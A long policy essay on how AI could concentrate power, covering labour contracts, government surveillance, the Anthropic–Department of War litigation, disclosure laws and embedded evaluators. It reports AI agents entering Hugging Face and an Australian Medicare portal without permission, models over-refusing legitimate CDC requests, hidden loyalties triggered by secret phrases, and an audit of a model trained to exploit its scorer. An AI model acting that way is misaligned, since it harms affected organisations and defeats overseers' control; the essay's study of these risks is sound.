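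A union can try to settle these questions in its contract with the employer. After striking for 148 days in 2023, Hollywood's writers won an agreement under which studios cannot require them to use AI, must tell them when material they receive was generated by AI, and cannot use AI output to reduce their credit. The agreement left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts. The same year, film and television performers won a contract that generally requires studios to get their consent and pay them before creating digital replicas of them. These clauses protect pay and credit but do less to keep future strikes effective.

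The video game performers' agreement of 2025 lets performers suspend their consent, during a strike, to the use of their digital replicas to generate new material. Without this right, an employer could keep using the replicas in place of the striking performers. Other unions could seek similar terms, such as a rule that an employer may not expand its use of AI to cover strikers' work.

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have kept more of their leverage. They struck for three days in October 2024. Their current contract, which runs until 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment but allows some semi-automated cranes with job guarantees. These terms may harm the public by making ports less efficient. Few other workers could win the same terms, because dockworkers already had unusual power to disrupt trade by closing ports. All of these contracts expire, and they bind only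 the employers that sign them.

German workers have a more permanent protection in works councils, which a firm's employees elect whether or not they belong to a union. An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation committee decides if the two sides can't agree. Since 2021 councils have found it easier to bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense. But in January 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that a council had no veto over employees' use of ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did in those accounts.

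Works councils can't call strikes, so they are better at limiting surveillance than at preserving workers' leverage. Worker seats on company boards don't seem to slow automation much. In a 2021 study of German firms, Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found that firms with worker representatives on their boards invested more in capital than firms without them.

### Laws on surveillance and dismissal

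The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It bars platforms from using personal data to predict whether someone will take part in collective action or to infer who belongs to a union. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must also provide private channels for workers to contact one another and their representatives. These could be especially valuable for couriers, who have no shared workplace in which to organise.

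The directive doesn't protect warehouse or office staff in ordinary jobs, and nobody yet knows how well national authorities will enforce it. Legislators could extend its ban on predicting union activity to every employer. This would be fairly safe, because it is hard to think of a legitimate reason for an employer to make such predictions.

California's 2026 law targets dismissals that rest on AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools. A rule against AI-only dismissals is a useful minimum, but an employer could satisfy it on paper by having a manager spend 30 seconds approving each recommendation. The rule would protect organisers better if employers also had to give unions records of how software ranked their members, so that unions could check whether active members were losing jobs or shifts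 more often than others.

### The people who build AI

Employees of AI companies have unusual leverage for now, because few people can do their work and rival firms compete to hire them. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed as chief executive. He returned to the job within days. The employees had used their leverage to undo a check on an executive, so such leverage doesn't always protect the public.

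Employees can also act together across rival firms. Early in 2026, after Anthropic rejected the US Department of War's terms for using its AI, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter calling for limits on military AI. The signatories complained that officials were trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. A joint letter helps reduce that fear because each group can see that the other is also willing to object.

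*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, had much more senior support. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that an early version had 1,171 signatories from leading AI companies and that the number had passed 1,200 by the next day. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

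The signatories disagreed about what should happen next, and they did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one Google researcher thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. Thezvi's supportive commentary, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that people with very different views could sign because the request was so narrow.

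*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment. Altman also said that AI companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. OpenAI had paused some of its own training, but in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman attributes the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in a week before the letter, so the pause is not evidence that the letter worked.

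None of the signers threatened to stop work. That probably made it easier for executives to join, but it also means the letter did not test what employees could force a company to do against its leaders' wishes.

Automated research would make such a test harder to win. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers refuse to work on a model because they believe it will put the chief executive's orders above the law. Their refusal could delay the project by months if the work depends on people, but it may cause little delay if AI agents do most of the research and the other 700 researchers can supervise them. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, so employees may have more leverage now than they will when they most need it.

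American labour law protects many employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union. But it does not protect supervisors, and it may not cover a dispute over what a company's AI will do to the public. Employees could use their current bargaining power to negotiate the missing protections. A contract could let them refuse specified work, such as building a hidden loyalty into a model, and forbid the company to give that work to AI agents instead. Someone outside the company would have to check its records of what the agents did, because otherwise it could reassign the work secretly.

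## Setting rules for AI in government, police and armed forces

Government officials, like an AI company's staff, can protect the public by refusing to do what they are asked. In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax service, a list of several hundred people linked to the opposition's presidential campaign and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. He locked it in his safe and handed it to a congressional committee the next year.

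If software that obeyed whoever ran the White House had chosen whom to audit, the audits would probably have gone ahead, and Congress might never have seen the list. Walters's refusal is an example of the cooperation constraint inside a government office. Forethought points out that loyal AI in the civil service could help a leader watch, censor and target opponents even if the army has no AI.

Staffing, as well as conscience, limited what the tax service could do. It could examine only a small share of tax returns, so each political audit would have taken staff away from other work. AI could remove the staffing limit too, even if no officials were replaced.

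### Powers that governments lacked the staff to use

In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the American law professor Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limitations still constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those constraints. The title refers to the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president controls the whole executive branch. No president has been able to direct some two million civil servants personally, so officials have decided most of what the government does each day.

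The cost of labour used to limit surveillance. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, and each sends and receives 100 short messages a day. At five seconds a message, reading them all would take about 870,000 people working eight hours every day. If each message is 30 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and a small language model costs ten cents per million tokens, the model could process them all for about $5.5 million a year, and most governments could afford ten times that.

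The estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining the messages and of checking what the model flags. If the model wrongly flagged one adult in 1,000 each month, officials would have 50,000 innocent people to look into. That would be a serious burden for a careful government, but a repressive one could skip the checks.

Selective enforcement means applying a law to some people who break it and ignoring others, often for reasons unrelated to the offence. In 1940 Robert Jackson, then the US attorney general, warned prosecutors that the law contained so many crimes that they could find a technical violation by almost anyone. He feared that they would pick the person first and then look for an offence. People need time to do that search, but AI could do it for every member of an opposition party.

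A 1985 Supreme Court case shows how a lack of staff can shape the law. About 674,000 young American men had failed to register for a possible draft, and the government at first prosecuted only those who had written to say they refused or had been reported by others. David Wayte, who had written such letters, argued that the policy punished protest. The court upheld it, partly because the government had no practical way yet to find everyone else. A government with AI that matched school, tax and phone records could find all 674,000 and still prosecute only the protesters.

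Defendants like Wayte would struggle to prove that this had happened. Since 1996, American defendants who claim selective prosecution have had to produce evidence that prosecutors left similar people alone before they can see the prosecutors' files. That evidence often appears only across a large number of cases. Suppose a tax office opens cases on 3% of people with a certain irregularity, but on 4% of opposition donors who have it. Among 1,000 such donors, it would open 40 cases instead of 30, and chance alone would produce a gap that large around 4% of the time. Among 10,000, it would open 400 instead of 300, which would almost never happen by chance. But an outsider could run this test only with access to every case.

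In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent support for Hamas, so that it could revoke their visas. The secretary of state already had wide discretion over visas, but his staff could hardly have read tens of thousands of accounts without it. That September, a federal judge in Boston ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech.

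Rozenshtein's claim that AI eliminates the human limits on government power is too strong for today's systems. Deporting a student still takes agents, detention space and usually an immigration judge. Issuing fines and cancelling benefits takes far fewer people, as in the Robodebt case, so AI will probably expand these powers first.

Legislators can reduce the danger of selective enforcement without regulating AI. They can repeal offences that nobody seriously wants to enforce, and require agencies to choose which minor cases to pursue by lottery or published criteria. An agency required to use a lottery would find it hard to explain a long run of cases against opposition donors.

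### Six systems in six countries

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems, expecting the features that help AI serve authoritarian ends to differ significantly between types of regime. They chose the systems using four criteria: credible evidence that the system used machine learning or other advanced statistics; a role in surveillance, predictive policing or information control; a spread of political regimes across the six; and enough public information in English.

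They followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, its public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, outside oversight, built-in safeguards and current state. At each stage, they looked for features that enabled any of six characteristics of authoritarian rule. The first, coercive capacity, is the executive's monopoly over force and other means of compulsion. Accountability erosion is the weakening of oversight, and symbolic safeguards are checks that exist but restrain nobody. Information control includes invasive monitoring and manipulating what people hear. Anticipatory repression means intimidating or detaining people before they act. Boundary control means drawing categories that exclude some groups, usually minorities, from political life and basic rights.

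| System | Where | Purpose | An enabling feature | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading licence plates | Police gave vague reasons for searches, so audits achieved little | Still expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Officers had wide discretion and inconsistent procedures | Still expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens more often | The city dropped it after bias audits |
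| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Identifying military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Policing | It combined medical, location and other data on Uyghurs | Still expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares by face | Police used it to find protesters | Still expanding |

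Contrary to their hypothesis, Sania and colleagues found that the enabling features did not divide neatly by type of regime. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenience for passengers, and by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. They also arrested past protesters pre-emptively before big holidays. In the United States, informal sharing of licence-plate data gave federal agencies a way around state laws that limit its use.

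The American system is also the most fragmented of the six. Businesses and homeowners' associations own the data their cameras collect, police search it, and Flock can't detect when a user abuses it. The network can escape oversight because nobody is clearly responsible for the whole, whereas a centralised system like Sfera escapes it because the people who run it answer to few others.

None of this required very capable AI. In Xinjiang, cameras used advanced image recognition, but investigators found that simple rules decided whom to detain.

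Six cases can show that a feature occurs in both democracies and autocracies, but not how often it occurs or whether it does as much damage in both. Sania and colleagues picked systems that already fitted a framework of AI-enabled authoritarianism and left the features that prevent abuse for later research. The systems also differ greatly. Lavender, for example, is a military system used in war on people who can't vote in Israeli elections, so studying it reveals little about how a democracy treats its own citizens. The researchers gathered most of their sources in a single month in 2025 and found much less about oversight of the Chinese, Russian and Israeli systems than of the other three.

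The last column of the table also suggests that the type of regime may matter more than the system's features. Officials formally dismantled only SlimmeCheck, in a democracy that had tested the system and published the results. This is one case, and the American and British systems kept growing, but it is a reason to study what happened to each system as well as how its owners designed it.

### Rules for government AI, and who could remove them

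Forethought wants governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, and AI companies to audit their systems for secret loyalties. Researchers and lawyers have proposed rules that such principles could include. Six come up often, and each depends on somebody who could also undo it.

The most basic rule is that AI should put the law above any individual's orders. In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI", meaning agents that refuse to break important laws even when the person instructing them insists. They warned against AI "henchmen" that are loyal to their principals and indifferent to the law. Anyone who can retrain the model or rewrite its instructions could remove this rule. A legislative majority could also defeat its purpose by changing the law, because the AI would follow the new law.

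A second rule would stop government AI from serving a political party. American law already bars most federal employees from campaigning at work, but it does not cover an agency's software, which could be used to draft attacks on the opposition. Even if the ban were extended to AI, someone would have to enforce it, and in February 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the head of the office that enforces the current ban. The rule would also give power to whoever defines "partisan", and an official could use it to remove models that give accurate but unwelcome answers.

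Rules could require several people to authorise grave actions, such as cutting off a city's communications or sending armed robots to control a crowd. American missile crews work in pairs so that no single officer can launch a weapon. But the president alone can order a launch, and the crews check only that the order is genuine. Requiring several authorisers protects the public only if they owe their jobs to different people. If a head of government appoints all of them, or an engineer can bypass the approval screen, one person can in effect still act alone.

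Splitting command of military systems applies the same idea to whole forces. Half of a country's armed drones might answer to regional governors, so that no single person could turn them all on the capital. The American National Guard works partly like this, since governors normally command it. However, a president can take over Guard units in some circumstances. Trump did so in California in June 2025 against the governor's wishes, though the Supreme Court stopped him from deploying the Guard in Illinois that December. Split command also makes forces slower to act together against an invader.

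Forethought also recommends buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Whether this helps depends on how the government uses their systems together. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of having built a hidden loyalty into its system. If four ministries each use a different supplier, the chance that at least one ministry has a compromised system is about 19%. If instead two suppliers' systems must agree before a grave action, the chance that both are compromised is 0.25%.

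Having several suppliers could also weaken another safeguard, which is a supplier's refusal to take part in unlawful uses. If each of four companies has a 70% chance of refusing an unlawful use, all four refuse only 24% of the time, so the government finds a willing supplier 76% of the time. With one supplier, it would find one 30% of the time. A minister could also get rid of an inconvenient supplier by changing the contract terms.

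The last rule is to keep logs that outsiders can read. A log achieves little if users can type anything as their reason, as Flock's search records show. Officials can also avoid the log by talking elsewhere, as senior members of the Trump administration did in March 2025 when they discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal chat with disappearing messages. A ministry that stores its own logs could delete them, and a minister could classify them. Copies should therefore go automatically to a body outside the ministry whose members are cleared to read secret material. With complete logs, that body could run the test for selective enforcement that no individual defendant can run.

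### Whether AI should refuse orders

Law-following AI would have to refuse some orders, and people seriously disagree about whether this protects or endangers democracy. Supporters can point to the law of war, which requires soldiers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as firing on prisoners. If a machine takes over a soldier's job, it seems reasonable for it to take over this duty too.

One objection is that somebody has to decide which orders a model will refuse, and at present this is mostly the company that trains it. Its executives are unelected and may have their own political views or commercial interests. A company that could make an army's AI refuse to take part in a coup could also make it refuse a lawful operation that the company disliked.

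Models also make mistakes about what is harmful. In 2025 a commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a similar refusal during an air raid could kill people before anyone fixed it. An enemy might cause such a refusal, for instance by planting false signs that a missile battery was a hospital.

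An AI system is less dangerous if it can only decline an order and report it, because the decision then stays with people. If it shut down a ministry because it judged the minister a criminal, it would be exercising power that nobody had given it. Reports of declined orders should go to someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee, since the commander who gave the order is the person least likely to act on them.

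It would also help if the legislature wrote the list of orders that AI systems refuse, and kept it short and public. The list could include firing on peaceful protesters or stopping legislators from meeting, but it should leave out disputes over whether a tax rule is constitutional, because judges can settle those in time. This wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a government must be able to override any machine in an emergency, but emergencies are also when leaders have most often claimed powers they didn't have, as South Korea's president did in 2024.

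### Anthropic and the Department of War

The first major legal fight over a supplier's limits on military AI began with a contract that Anthropic won in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, with the Department of Defense, which the administration renamed the Department of War that September. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Both sides accept most of the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

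Anthropic's terms allowed defence users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing laws. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

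The relationship also suffered after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that this raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei assured the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

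Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from government work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that it was indispensable. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, saying that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".

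The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Michael wrote a four-page justification the following week. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said they were "very close".

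Agencies stopped using Claude within days. Over a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year. Yet in April, officials and Anthropic were discussing how the government could use the company's new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

### Two laws and two rulings

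The department had used two different procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation made under the other law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the appeals judges gave more weight to the problem of courts managing military procurement during a war than to one company's financial losses.

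| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Need for a hostile motive | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
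| Advance notice | The government owed it and didn't give it | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | For Anthropic on nearly every claim, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. Government lawyers dropped their claim that it could and relied instead on distrust of the company. They also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. In Lin's view, the timing of the measures and the officials' words showed that they wanted to make an example of a critic. She noted, however, that the department was free to choose another supplier.

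The D.C. Circuit's majority also considered future versions of Claude, which the department will need and whose behavior Anthropic shapes through training. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it denies its user a function. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) adds that the majority considered such manipulation certain because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks.

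Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulation" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she read the term as covering only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's reading could also affect law-following AI. If training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation whatever the reason, a company that trained its model to refuse unlawful orders might face the same designation. The department could defend the designation without saying that it needed a model for unlawful uses. It could argue that the model might mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one, and courts defer considerably to the government on national security.

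On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

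The designation under the 2018 law still stands. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to put contractors at risk. A contractor that uses Claude in its government work could now break its contract or have to rebuild its product.

### Should a supplier set the limits?

The department's strongest argument is about accountability to voters, who elect the president and the Congress that funds the army but do not elect Amodei. Thayer (2026), writing for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. A commander can't base plans on a tool whose maker may object halfway through a campaign. Michael said Anthropic told him in December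 that the department would have to call for permission if it ever needed an exception to the company's limits. Letting one company forbid two uses for good reasons would also let others forbid many more for bad reasons.

The department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, the only effect of Anthropic's limits was to give a private company a veto.

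But the law leaves more room than Parnell's statement suggests. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it bought phone location data, including data on Americans, and didn't believe it needed a warrant. An AI system could combine such purchases into detailed profiles of millions of people, and the department's lawyers might well consider that lawful. Government lawyers have stretched the law before. In 2002 the Justice Department advised the CIA that waterboarding prisoners wasn't torture. A contract that permits "all lawful uses" therefore depends heavily on the user's view of what is lawful.

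Anthropic could also say that it never tried to stop the department from buying elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers, and many manufacturers tell customers what their products can't safely do. This defense against the charge of a veto is stronger for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's objection was mostly about reliability, than for surveillance, where it was also about values.

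The many groups that supported Anthropic in court included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Rozenshtein also filed a brief on its side. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta urged the full court to rehear the case. This range of support suggests that concern about punishing a supplier extends well beyond people who would set the same limits as Anthropic.

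However, a supplier's contract is a weak safeguard. Anthropic couldn't see whether the department was keeping to the terms, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

Congress could turn both limits into law, which would bind every supplier and any model the department built for itself. Voters could then replace the legislators who wrote the limits. Congress could also decide what the department may do to a company that refuses its demands. The department should be free to drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but it shouldn't be able to use a law against sabotage to punish a company that stated its terms openly.

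## Holding AI companies to account from outside

Congress can't set sensible limits on military AI if it doesn't know what AI companies have built. To contest a company's power, Congress, prosecutors, reporters and rival firms need to know which models exist before release, who can use them without the usual restrictions, what instructions the models follow, and how the company uses its computing power. Forethought recommends that developers share much of this, including their models' capabilities and specifications (documents that describe how a model should behave).

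Suppose the head of an AI company keeps its strongest unreleased model for himself and a few colleagues. He uses half the company's computers to work out how to defeat a bill, discredit its supporters and make ministries dependent on his products. Much of this might be legal, and outsiders would need all four kinds of information to notice it.

### What current rules reveal

The EU's AI Act comes closest to revealing unreleased models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, which can be before training ends. But the duty applies only to models meant for the EU market, so a company probably wouldn't have to report a model it uses only internally. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of catastrophic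 risks from internal use. Neither law gives the public this information. In June 2026, President Trump asked developers to submit models for voluntary review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

No current rule requires AI companies to publish a list of who has unrestricted access to their models. Unrestricted versions exist. For example, OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version to test (METR 2026).

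OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave, but they do so by choice. Anthropic's covers its general-access models but not some specialised ones, so it may not describe the model a ministry or an executive is using.

Companies reveal the least about computing power. The EU can ask how much a developer used to train a model, but no rule makes a company publish how it divides its machines among customers, research and its own projects. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing information among the things the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

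### Which rules bind

| Instrument | Binding? | Who enforces it | Does it cover political power? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes | European Commission | Partly | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | State attorney general | No | In force since January 2026 |
| California's 2026 auditor laws | Sets up a process for validating auditors | California | No | Signed in autumn 2026 |
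| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | State attorney general | No | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Yes | Illinois | Mainly safety | Enacted; requires safety audits |
| White House Accord | No | Nobody | No | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Only by contract | The companies and evaluators | Only if their agreements allow it | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI |

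The EU has the strongest powers. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, which is broad enough to cover an attack on democratic institutions. But the code of practice that most leading developers follow concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

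SB 53 is narrower, covering risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks by the model, or loss of control over it. The executive in the example could comply fully with SB 53. The RAISE Act, which New York amended to follow California's law closely, has the same limitation but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

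The federal government may also override the states. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws and consider withholding grants from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, would set a federal standard. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. These requirements might reveal a lead in automated research that outsiders could not otherwise see.

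Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In the one-page document, they promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee both, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The controls concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into systems they shouldn't. They do not address executives who misuse a model that works as they intended, and nor does the rest of the document. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

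CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the companies set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. Each company agreed to hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each also "will aim to" have the board committee review its compliance by the same January date. A company that misses these deadlines will face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

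### From June to September

OpenAI's AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. For at least 72 days after the access, the government could not investigate because it did not know about it.

OpenAI took at least a month, and possibly three, to notice the incident, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. Reporting deadlines can shorten only the second delay, because they start when a company discovers an incident. California allows 15 days and New York will allow 72 hours. To notice incidents sooner, a company has to monitor its agents better or let someone outside search its records.

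Even a strict reporting deadline might not have helped Australia. California's law covers an incident only if it involves death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Getting into a portal might not qualify, and even if it did, the report would have gone to California's emergency office rather than to Australia. Legislators could close this gap by requiring developers to notify any organisation whose systems their AI enters without permission, within days of finding out.

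*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that, for now, AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, since incident laws exist and outside investigators have published reports. But the company is usually the first to judge whether an event counts as an incident, and others may not know enough to disagree.

### Evaluators inside the companies

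Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses the most serious risks, which may arise while a company is using the model internally. A test of the final version could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because that happened much earlier in development. The same argument applies to concentration of power, because an executive who wants exclusive access to a model may never release it.

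The evaluators also had little freedom to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report.

Anthropic now gives METR much more freedom. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has given up the right to block their reports. It can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic gives less freedom to evaluators it trusts less, such as SecureBio, a biosafety group that needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

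OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

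The rule about employees matters especially for detecting an abuse of power. If a researcher told Apollo that an executive had ordered a private version of a model, there might be no technical record to prove it, and Apollo would have to ask the company to confirm an accusation against its own executive.

Evaluators can also depend on a company for money. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own its shares. But its first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company. METR could more easily withstand losing a company's goodwill because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six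 months, according to its August funding update.

Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its inspectors, an AI company can decline to renew an evaluator's contract, and it would have the strongest reason to do so after a damaging report.

### Looking for hidden loyalties

A hidden loyalty in a model could spread to every ministry or army that uses the model, so one successful deception inside a company could defeat many outside checks. Testers can't rely on asking the model questions, because it could behave perfectly until it receives a signal. If the signal were six words picked at random from a list of 7,776, there would be about 2 × 10²³ possible phrases, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need around seven million years to try them all.

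Auditors therefore need to examine the training data, the training code and the model's internal workings as well as its answers. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this kind of audit by training a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could inspect its internals and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

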